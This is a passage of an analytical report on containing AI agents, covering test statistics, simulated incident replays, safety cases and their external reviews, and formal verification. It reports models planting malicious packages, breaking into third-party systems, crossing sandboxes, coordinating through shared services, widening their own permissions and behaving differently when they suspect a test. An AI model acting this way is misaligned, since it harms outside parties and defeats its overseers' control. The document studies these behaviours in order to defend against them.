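Suppose a review is complete and finds no failures. If every run has the same chance *p* of failing and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

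The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this upper limit the 95% bound.

If all 122 of AISI's runs in July had been clean, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 2.5%. For 141,006 clean runs it would be about 0.002%, which still allows some 210 failures in ten million runs. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in a million, a developer would need about three million clean runs. Drills are much rarer than test runs, and a year of successful monthly drills is compatible with a failure rate as high as about 22% (the approximation gives a slightly higher figure for so few trials).

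Short pilots are especially likely to mislead. Agents went out of scope in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or about 8%. At that rate, no agent would go out of scope in more than 40% of ten-run pilots.

The formula also depends on conditions that contained agents often break:

- Independence. A thousand runs behind the same firewall rule come close to being one test of that rule. Runs that can leave notes for each other aren't independent either.
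- A constant failure rate. An agent that is still learning about its environment may fail to get out for weeks and then succeed every time. A clean record with one model also gives little information about its successor.
- Opportunity. If only 1% of the 141,006 runs gave the agent any reason to leave its task, there were really about 1,410 tests, and the bound for runs of that kind rises to about 0.2%.
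- Detection. If reviewers recognise only half of all failures, the bound doubles.

The second condition matters most for a capable agent. The formula assumes that failure is random and equally likely on every run, but an agent that searches for a way out can make failure more likely.

### Replaying the incidents in simulation

Researchers can recreate the conditions that led to a rare failure and measure how often it happens, instead of waiting for it to recur. Anthropic did this with an automated auditor, an AI system that simulates the environment and tries to draw out bad behaviour. One scenario was a hacking exercise, set on a simulated internet, that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

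Mythos 5's exact rate over 150 runs was 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The difference between those two could easily be due to chance. Five other models ranged from 12% to 39%.

The improvement on Mythos 5 is probably real, but the percentages do not predict how often these models would cause harm outside a simulation. The auditor was trying to provoke them, which raises the rates, and Anthropic does not know how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission. The models also took severely harmful actions only when their reasoning described something, correctly, as fake. Mythos 5 described the whole environment as fake in about three-quarters of its harmful runs, and in the rest it described the people or accounts involved that way. The rates could also be too low, because a model that recognises a test may behave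 better in it.

The models' ranking depends on the scenario. In another test, on coding tasks that a model could complete only by probing or crossing its sandbox boundary, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Sonnet 4.6's higher rate seems inconsistent with Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 performed worst across all the replications. Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in four runs, had one of the lower rates in the hacking scenario, at 22%.

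The third scenario imitated part of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of the eight production models carried out the attack. Results like this are hard to interpret without evidence that the test can detect the behaviour. Anthropic had such evidence, because a model it had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating attacked in 38% of runs. The margin of error on that figure suggests about 50 runs. If each production model had the same number, any one of them could still have a true attack rate of up to about 6%.

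Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. The company has since added the three scenarios to its standard pre-release tests, but expects that other gaps remain.

### The Boundary Assurance Stack

Raftari's Boundary Assurance Stack arranges many of these tests and controls into five layers. The first is a list of permitted targets and actions that software can enforce, and a safe way for the agent to give up. The second limits the agent's tools, passwords and computing power to what the task needs. The third enforces the network boundary from outside the systems the agent could control. The fourth monitors actions and effects, and the fifth sets stop conditions in advance and names the people responsible.

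Most of this resembles what the developers adopted in August, because Raftari drew on their reports. The main addition is seven hypotheses, and testing them could show that the design is wrong. Nobody has tested them in a controlled experiment, although some events of 2026 bear on them.

| Hypothesis | Related evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Enforced scope lists prevent more violations than written instructions | In Anthropic's replays, a reminder of the scope had less effect after a few more turns |
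| A safe way to quit reduces boundary probing on unsolved tasks | In replays, Anthropic's research model quit every time when it had permission |
| Separate passwords and storage reduce coordination between runs | OpenAI removed the shared password but not the shared service, and coordination returned |
| Network controls outside the research environment resist attack better | No direct comparison |
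| Combining several kinds of signal detects coordination earlier | No direct comparison |
| Stop rules set in advance shorten the response | OpenAI's staff had discretion in June and let the run continue |
| Pre-run checks, independent enforcement and monitoring together beat any one control | No direct comparison |

The last hypothesis is too easy to satisfy, since three controls would probably work better than one even if the three were poorly chosen. Comparing the stack with a cheaper package of ordinary controls would be more informative. Raftari's conditions for rejecting the design include conventional controls working equally well at lower cost, and unmanageable numbers of false alarms.

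The proposed experiments would use a simulated company network with no route to the public internet. In some trials, the network would be sealed but contain planted weaknesses. In others, researchers would tell the agent it was offline but leave a decoy internet within reach, and the correct response would be to stop and report the connection. Researchers would add the layers one at a time and then together to see what each contributes. The design is sensible, but the results would again come from simulations.

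Raftari also proposes scoring a boundary on six aspects and combining the scores, either by taking the lowest or, if failures are roughly independent, by multiplying them. Six scores of 0.9 give 0.9 by the first method and 0.53 by the second. A planner could make the same boundary look strong or weak by choosing the method, so the individual scores are more useful than the total. Raftari describes the mathematical model as a plan for research rather than a working predictor.

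### Realistic tests and safe ones

Simulations are the safest tests, but their results may not match what a model could or would do with real access. AISI left its July exercise online to make it more realistic.

Part of the conflict disappears if evaluators measure skill and willingness separately. A model that can exploit a flaw in a program can usually do so whether or not the program is connected to anything, so evaluators can test many skills offline. Some skills, such as finding useful material on the open web, are still hard to test that way. A test of willingness needs a convincing setting, but the attack can be easy. In its imitation of the Hugging Face case, Anthropic kept the attacks simple so that the result would reflect what the models were willing to do.

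Evaluators can also adjust each part of the boundary separately. Under AISI's sandboxing guidelines, a senior person responsible and a technical lead make separate choices about tools, host and network for each evaluation, based on its risk. Since July, AISI has required evaluation teams to justify internet access, and it is building finer network controls into its hacking exercises. METR's platform can already limit an agent to named websites and mostly to reading them, although METR warns that data can still leave through a permitted site.

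Willingness is harder to test because the test has to seem real to a model that may be looking for signs of a simulation. Anthropic suspects that its models tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulated environments. If so, a deployed agent might treat a real customer's system as a practice target, and only a very realistic test would reveal this.

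Evaluators could begin offline, then give the model access to a few named sites under live monitoring, and widen access further only if an important question remains. If an offline test underestimates a model, a later stage may correct the error. A test on the open internet can harm people who never agreed to take part, and correcting the test afterwards does not undo that harm.

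## Safety cases and proofs that a boundary will hold

Tests, drills and log reviews each give evidence about one part of a containment plan, but somebody still has to decide whether the evidence as a whole justifies running the agent. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and rail use a safety case to make this decision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The billing company's assumptions, A1 to A9, list what has to be true for the boundary to hold, and a safety case also has to give reasons to believe them.

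In a common format for safety cases, a claim is a statement that could turn out false, and evidence is an observation or document relevant to it. An argument is the reasoning for why some evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish a larger claim.

### A safety case for the billing test

The billing company might write this case for a week of testing with its gate:

```
TOP CLAIM   A week of testing will harm nobody outside the company
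|
ARGUMENT    The agent can affect outsiders only through the network,
|           through the machine it runs on, or through a repair
|           that the company installs
|
+-- CLAIM 1   The sandbox can connect only to the gate and the AI model
|   EVIDENCE  The boundary check passes before every run
|
+-- CLAIM 2   The gate contacts only addresses on the approved list
|   EVIDENCE  It refused all 500 unapproved addresses in a test
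|
+-- CLAIM 3   The agent cannot break out of its virtual machine
|   EVIDENCE  A red team tried for two days and failed
|
+-- CLAIM 4   The company installs no harmful repair
    EVIDENCE  An engineer reviews every repair
```

A defeater is a reason to doubt a step or a piece of evidence in a safety case. The company can look for at least one against each part:

| Part | Defeater |
|---|---|
| Claim 1 | A colleague may open a connection after the check |
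| Claim 2 | The 500 test addresses were all ordinary ones, and the agent may send a stranger one |
| Claim 3 | The red team used a weaker model than the one in the test |
| Claim 4 | The engineer may approve repairs without reading them |
| Argument | An approved address may accept uploads as well as supply packages |

The defeater against the argument is the easiest to miss. Suppose the approved list includes a public registry where anyone can publish software, such as PyPI, where Mythos 5 did so. The gate contacts only approved addresses, so Claim 2 is true, and the other three claims may be true as well. But the four claims support the top claim only under the unstated assumption that contacting an approved address affects nobody. Without that assumption, more evidence for any of the four would not help.

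The company could answer this defeater by making the gate block uploads and adding a claim that it does, supported by a test. It could also narrow the top claim. If it does neither, it should state the remaining risk and explain why it accepts that risk.

### DeepMind's case that its model could not scheme

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers came from the nonprofit SaferAI, Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, and City St George's, University of London, and each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

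The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their concerns, so they would not influence each other. They then checked the logic of each step, worked out for themselves how a model used inside the company might cause severe harm, and weighed the evidence. They tried to show the system was unsafe, an approach Leveson recommends because a case's authors tend to look for evidence that supports it.

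DeepMind's argument has a simple form:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and how people are using it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The case also looks robust, because the model only has to lack one of the two abilities. DeepMind supported the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

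The reviewers responded with three counter-cases, structured arguments that a safety case has not established its conclusion. One challenges the tests. Nine of the eleven awareness tests check whether the model notices that it has to change a settings file to finish its task, so Barrett and colleagues count only about three distinct tests. They also think only two of the five stealth tests give meaningful support. DeepMind acknowledged that a model might fail such tests on purpose. The reviewers conclude that the results are moderate evidence that the model lacks the skills tested, but only weak evidence that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use.

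They also note that other industries typically require a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. By the 3/*n* rule, a developer would need about three billion independent trials without a failure to support that figure by testing alone.

According to another counter-case, DeepMind offered evidence only about the product. Results for one version of a model do not automatically apply to the next, and a flaw in the test software could distort every result. DeepMind's case also doesn't describe how the company would resist commercial pressure to weaken controls.

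The remaining counter-case, on human oversight, is the most relevant to containment. It is also the most damaging, because it undermines the first premise.

### Oversight assumed rather than shown

DeepMind argued in its safety case that only a model with exceptional stealth could cause severe harm. Its reasoning was that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI system under comparable oversight would need comparable skill. A diagram in the case cites "threat modelling and examples" in support of this argument, but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph asserting it. They call it an intuitive analogy and identify three assumptions behind it.

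One assumption is that ordinary oversight has been enough to prevent severe harm by insiders. The reviewers cite two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million when faulty code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Neither case required stealth, because the people involved had privileged access and the usual checks failed.

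CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital, whose loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both cases were accidents, so they provide little evidence of how often a deliberate attempt would succeed. They still refute the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and a deliberate error can look exactly like an accidental one.

The analogy also assumes that companies will watch AI systems at least as closely as they watch employees. DeepMind did not specify who reviews the model's work, who can approve its actions, how quickly anyone can intervene or how they would stop it. It also did not describe the model's tasks, its tools or how many copies would run at once. The term "internal deployment" is unclear too, since it could mean use by DeepMind's own researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers expect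 oversight to be weaker in practice than planned, because review takes time that companies would rather save, a model can produce more work than people can check, and people relax permission checks as they come to trust a system.

Finally, AI systems would have to resemble employees in the ways that matter for oversight, but they act faster and at greater scale, and copies of one model can all make the same mistake at once. DeepMind noted that a model with superhuman coding ability might get past human reviewers without much stealth, because the reviewers would not understand its work. The experiments with radiologists and Claude Code users showed that reviewers are also prone to automation bias and fatigue. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without being detected.

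The reviewers add that oversight may not stay independent. If AI systems help write the software that later monitors AI systems and logs their activity, a fault in the models can become a fault in the safeguard.

If oversight is weaker than DeepMind assumed, a model needs less stealth to cause harm, and it could have enough even if it falls short of the most skilled humans. The safety case would then have to rest on the awareness tests alone, where the evidence was weak.

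DeepMind clarified its top claim before the review began and could comment on a draft. The reviewers describe this contact but mention no response to their criticisms. DeepMind's original case had already listed several of these points as defeaters, including the speed of AI systems and the economic pressure to relax oversight. DeepMind called them important but expected its case to hold in the near future. It neither estimated the risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

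DeepMind has a reasonable defence. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case to make a deployment decision or had published it as exploratory research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. They also praised the case as unusually explicit about its own structure, which made such detailed criticism possible. Their complaints about departures from a format that Bloomfield helped to develop matter less. But their objection about oversight does not depend on the format, and OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let a run continue after an alert supports it.

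### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar kind of argument about the company's own models. It argues from eight claims that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. Two of the claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company previously rated this risk "very low".

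In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this part of the report for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

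The doubt about detection matters even if the conclusion is correct, because an assessment that would come out "low" whether the risk is low or high provides little evidence. Suppose a developer is 80% sure that the risk is low, and its method gives a "low" result 95% of the time when the risk is low. If the method also gives a "low" result 80% of the time when the risk is high, that result should raise the developer's confidence only to about 83%. If it does so only 20% of the time when the risk is high, confidence should rise to 95%.

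Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they kept all their conclusions, changing only minor points in response to its feedback. They describe the review as relatively lightweight.

METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict on another of Anthropic's arguments, that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report, which included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had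 been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In each of these reviews, the developer's conclusion held up better than the argument for it. This is somewhat reassuring about the models of mid-2026, but a developer that reaches the right conclusion through inadequate reasoning can't reliably tell when that conclusion stops being true.

### A question no procedure can always answer

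Mathematical proof can provide stronger evidence than testing because it can cover cases nobody has tried. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will cause harm. This well-known argument seems to rule out proofs of containment.

They start by supposing that such a procedure exists. Call it *H*, and suppose that it always gives a correct answer about any program and any input. Now take some program *T* with an input *i*, and build a new program that does two things:

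1. Run *T* on *i* in a simulation that cannot harm anybody.
2. If *T* ever finishes, do something harmful.

The new program causes harm exactly when *T* finishes on *i*. Running *H* on the new program would therefore show whether *T* finishes on *i*. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program and input, so *H* cannot exist.

The proof is sound, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that no single procedure can be right about every possible program. A procedure could still be right about many programs, or reject any program it cannot decide. The proof also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. On a real machine, which has finite memory, a procedure could in principle find the answer, but the search would usually take far too long to be useful.

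More importantly for containment, a boundary doesn't have to predict what a program will do. The billing company's gate might follow this rule:

```
when the agent requests address r:
    if r is on the approved list, contact r
    otherwise, refuse
```

Only one line contacts anything, and it runs only if *r* is on the list, so the gate never contacts an unapproved address, whatever the agent requests. This also holds for the program in the impossibility proof. The gate cannot determine whether *T* will finish, but if *T* does finish and the program then requests an unapproved address, the gate blocks the request.

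No general procedure can determine whether the agent will cause harm, so the company instead checks whether an address is on a list, which a computer can do immediately. The resulting proof establishes less than a proof that the agent will cause no harm. The gate will refuse some harmless requests, and it will pass a harmful one if the address is on the list.

### What containment verification proves

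Moon and Varshney apply the same idea to a whole agent framework, the software that turns a model's output into actions. They rank guarantees by the cases they cover:

| Guarantee | Cases it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Those somebody has tested | Red teaming, monitoring, ordinary sandboxes |
| Distributional | Those drawn from an assumed range of inputs | Alignment training |
| Universal | Every action that the interface can express | Containment verification |

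The ranking is by breadth, not usefulness. A guarantee that a trivial rule always holds may prevent less harm than a well-tested sandbox.

To get a universal guarantee, researchers represent the model as an unspecified procedure that may return any action. The proof then has to hold for every possible sequence of actions. It still holds if the model is cleverer or more hostile, because such a model can only choose from actions the proof already covers.

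The proof's two premises are that the abstract model is always safe and that each step of the framework matches a step of the model. The framework and the model start in matching states, so by induction every run of the framework, however long, matches a safe run of the model. Matching steps also carry the policy over from the model to the framework, so no run of the framework can break it.

Moon and Varshney proved that PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework, reads files only inside a chosen folder, uses only approved tools and stops after a set number of steps. The interface they used allows four kinds of action. Claude models wrote the formal descriptions and proofs in Dafny, a programming language whose built-in proof checker verified them.

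A checker can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it proves anything useful. In one experiment, the standard template had no field that fitted what the agent did. The model writing the description left the nearest field empty, so the rule about that field was true only because it had nothing to apply to, just as "the gate refused every unapproved request in this log" is true of an empty log. The proof passed the Dafny verifier and all three of the experiment's quality checks, even though the agent's actual behaviour was unprotected. The paper recommends also checking that each rule applies to something that can happen.

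### What stays outside the proof

The guarantee still depends on effect exclusivity, the unproved assumption that the agent cannot bypass the verified interface. The proof also does not cover flaws in the hardware, the operating system, or Python, which runs the finished framework. Nor does it cover timing effects and other side channels. Moon and Varshney therefore want operators to run the framework inside a sandbox as well.

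The paper argues that its guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, but the theorem relies on effect exclusivity, the assumption that the agent can act only through the interface. A more capable agent is more likely to find an unknown flaw that lets it bypass the interface, which can make the assumption false without affecting the proof. The risk depends mostly on what the interface allows. An agent limited to four simple actions has little chance to attack the layers beneath, but if it can run arbitrary commands, as many coding agents can, the proof establishes almost nothing about what those commands will do.

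The proof also doesn't cover the choice of policy. A permitted action can do harm, and the incidents of 2026 include several examples. OpenAI allowed its agents to use the package service, so a proof that they contacted nothing else would have been correct even while they exchanged messages there. AISI had allowed access to the open internet. In the exercises where a fictional target shared its name with a real company, a policy that listed the target by name might have authorised the attack on the real company.

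### The falling cost of proof

For decades, the main objection to formal proof was its cost. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel whose developers proved in 2009 that its code does what its specification says. The proof took about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of code. Few companies could afford that for ordinary software, and later changes to the code could require more work on the proof.

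Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026), which is more than any person could read. But a small checking program verifies each step, so people can accept a proof from a model they do not trust, as long as they trust the checker and understand what the proof establishes.

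Claude took the statements it proved from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only some inputs, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs will not crash, misuse memory or fail their built-in checks on any input under 64 MB. While working on the proofs, Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

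These results are not directly comparable with seL4's. The absence of crashes is a weaker property than full agreement with a specification, since a gate could forward every request without ever crashing. The proofs also assume simplified models of Linux and one type of processor, so they do not cover flaws in the real software or hardware. But Claude has also proved agreement with a specification. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a proof that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, conforms to the published standard.

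The effort of proof has therefore fallen most for small, well-specified programs, such as the billing company's gate. Its engineers could reasonably ask a model to prove Claim 2 and spend their own time checking that the statement means what they intended. The proof would replace the test of 500 addresses. It would not support Claims 1, 3 and 4, or the assumption that an approved address accepts no uploads.

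## When systems and conditions change after the plan is written

A proof about the billing company's gate applies only to the version of the program that was checked. If an engineer later edits the gate, the proof no longer covers the program in use. The rest of a safety case can go out of date in the same way, usually with less warning.

### Four kinds of change

The agent can become more capable after the plan is written. AISI admits it was too slow to revisit its judgement on internet access as models improved. It says all its other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls. Only the hacking exercises still relied on the old judgement, and those were where a stronger model could do the most damage with internet access.

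The agent's permissions can grow. The billing agent might start with access to the code, gain access to the complaints system in March because the bug reports are there, and get permission to install small fixes in May. Each request takes a manager two minutes to approve, and none seems like a reason to reopen the plan. Agents can also widen their own permissions. In June, after agents had taken over OpenAI's package service, one of them created a lasting user account there, so a list of the permissions people had granted would have been incomplete.

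People can reconfigure the environment. OpenAI attributes accidental security gaps to human error, to several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks, and to people changing a system without knowing that it matters for security. OpenAI's own settings also varied between workloads. In May, one training run had no internet access, while another a few days later could reach the web through a controlled cache. A plan that assumed the same settings across "the research environment" would have been wrong about one of these runs.

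Commercial pressure can lead companies to loosen the rules. This is the hardest change to document, because companies rarely record that they skipped a check to save money, but the expense of following the rules is easier to see. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. If that is added to the computing used for the monitored work, monitoring takes about one-sixth of the total. After a few months without incidents, somebody will probably suggest monitoring only a sample. That might be right, but the lack of incidents is poor evidence for it, since the monitoring may have prevented them.

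### A plan reviewed once a year

METR measures capability by a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a human expert needs. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If *d* is the doubling time and *t* is the time between reviews, the horizon grows between reviews by a factor of

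2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>.

For a yearly review, this is 2<sup>12/3.6</sup>, or about 10. The table compares that with the slower trend METR (2026) found for 2019 to 2025, when horizons doubled about every 196 days.

| Time between reviews | Growth at the current rate | Growth at the older rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.9 times |
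| 12 months | 10 times | 3.6 times |

Suppose the billing company's red team thinks a skilled person would need 20 hours to find a way out of the sandbox, and the agent's horizon is 3 hours. At the current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon reaches 20 hours after 3.6 × log<sub>2</sub>(20/3) months, or just under ten. With a yearly review, the company would spend the last two months before the review relying on its version of A8 (that the agent cannot find and use an unknown flaw) when it was no longer true.

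Ten months is also an optimistic estimate, because by then the agent would already succeed half the time. Even a one-in-ten chance per run is too high if the company starts forty runs. If the runs were independent, at least one would succeed 98.5% of the time, but they probably aren't. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent that, on tasks close to its horizon, succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Against some sandboxes, then, forty attempts may be no more dangerous than one.

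The growth rate seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change in either direction would put the yearly growth factor between about 8 and 13. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the example, the ten months could then be anywhere from five and a half to fourteen.

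A tenfold rise in a model's time horizon doesn't always mean the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that models got from 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Today's best models are well past 30 minutes, so their next tenfold rise would probably reflect a real gain in ability.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is much more sceptical. He compares horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October. This is a serious objection to forecasts about office work, which is messy and hard to score. It is weaker for containment because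 getting through a barrier is more like a benchmark task. The task is fairly self-contained, and the agent can usually tell at once whether it has succeeded.

It seems sensible to review a containment plan at least every three months if it relies on the agent's weakness, though a plan that would hold against a much stronger agent can be reviewed less often.

### Tests and products

A plan can also go wrong when someone applies evidence from one setting to another. OpenAI's preliminary finding is that break-ins could fall more than a hundredfold with a production setup instead of a bare test setup, which suggests that the two can differ greatly. However, OpenAI attributes the drop to the ChatGPT setup in one passage of its report and to the setup of Codex, its coding product, in another.

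A hundredfold reduction is large, but how many failures remain depends on the number of runs. If 5% of runs go wrong in the bare setup, 0.05% would go wrong in the product, which is still ten runs in 20,000. Even a few failures can matter. In July, a single agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them where the other agents could use them.

Tests without safeguards can make a model look more dangerous than the product. They can also make it look safer, because customers connect tools that the testers never saw, give conflicting instructions and leave agents running for longer than any test. OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board. Some agents in those tests had far more room to reason than OpenAI's products allow. If the company later sells longer runs, its products will move closer to the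 conditions in which the tests went wrong.

One partial remedy is to build tests from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecasts misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment on the company's internal Codex traffic. Such tests should cover ordinary combinations of tools and requests better than a hacking exercise does, but they can't cover uses that nobody has tried yet. Staff at an AI company may also use an agent differently from staff at a hospital or a bank.

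### Pirbright and Fukushima

Other industries have longer experience of containment plans that went out of date, and official inquiries have documented some of the failures in detail.

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, a viral infection of cattle, sheep and pigs, broke out on a farm in Surrey, England. The farm was a few miles from Pirbright, where a research institute and the vaccine maker Merial shared a site, and the virus was a laboratory strain that no longer circulated among animals. In its final report that September, the UK's Health and Safety Executive concluded that the virus had probably escaped through the site's drains.

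Waste water from vaccine production went through a first treatment that could leave some virus alive, then through underground pipes to a plant that would destroy the rest. Containment therefore depended on those pipes being sealed. Investigators found damaged pipes, tree roots and unsealed manholes. They thought that heavy rain in July had probably helped the virus reach the soil, and that vehicles from building work on the site had carried contaminated mud past the first infected farm. The institute and Merial had also disagreed about who should maintain part of the pipework. The laboratories' own rules could have stayed the same while the pipes, the weather and the traffic on the site changed.

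The tsunami hazard at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan stayed the same after engineers chose the site, but estimates of it rose. The original permit assumed a tsunami of at most 3.1 metres. The operator, TEPCO, raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002, and in 2008 an internal calculation gave waves of up to 15.7 metres. According to the government's investigation committee, TEPCO's managers doubted the calculation and asked an engineering society to study the method. They had not strengthened the plant's defences by 11 March 2011, when waves of roughly 14 to 15 metres reached it.

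The plant's design also assumed that any total loss of power would be short. Under Japanese safety guidance, designers did not have to consider a long one, because they could expect the power lines or generators to be repaired. The earthquake cut the outside supply, and the tsunami then flooded most of the emergency generators, along with switchboards and some of the batteries. Three reactors melted down. One air-cooled generator on higher ground kept running and saved reactors 5 and 6. A commission of Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power.

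TEPCO received a warning three years before the Fukushima accident, but its procedures did not automatically require anyone to do more with a new estimate than study it. OpenAI was in a similar position in June, and now accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The comparison with AI has limits. An AI system can search for weaknesses in its containment and try again after they are fixed, which a virus or the sea cannot do. The danger from AI can also double every few months, much faster than the Pirbright drains decayed or the danger to Fukushima grew. These differences make the AI case harder, but the fixes can be quicker. Replacing drains or raising a sea wall can take years and a great deal of money, while a company can often close a network connection in minutes, so it has less excuse for waiting until a study is finished.

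### Capability thresholds

Several AI companies have published policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated capability. In OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, the top level for hacking is "Critical". A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets given only a general goal.

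On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was at this level. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company isolated test environments, restricted the model's network and tool access, monitored every agent run and halted any work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presented the Hugging Face incident and the Astra results as separate signs of growing risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. OpenAI then released Astra broadly but reserved its most powerful hacking capabilities for a limited group of testers, as *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) had reported it would.

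The trigger worked well in one respect, because OpenAI tightened containment when it could no longer rule out the danger, more than three weeks before it was sure. A company that waits for certainty has to keep using the old containment plan while it gathers evidence.

The "Critical" threshold was too high to serve as the main trigger for containment. By Constantin's account, every earlier OpenAI model was rated one level lower, at "High", including GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the break-in at Hugging Face a month before the Astra announcement. A plan due for revision only at "Critical" would have gone unrevised throughout July.

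OpenAI also began rewriting the framework in August. A company should learn from an incident, and the new version may well be stricter. But a threshold is harder to rely on if the company can change it while a model is approaching it, so outsiders need to see both versions and the reasons for the change.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for the speed of AI progress. It is met if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to be advancing twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause is plausibly AI doing the research. In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of the question and saw only the public version. METR's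 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could support more than one reading.

A trigger isn't much use if people can't agree on whether it has been met. A change in the doubling time also affects every other review date. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, the increase between yearly reviews would be a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

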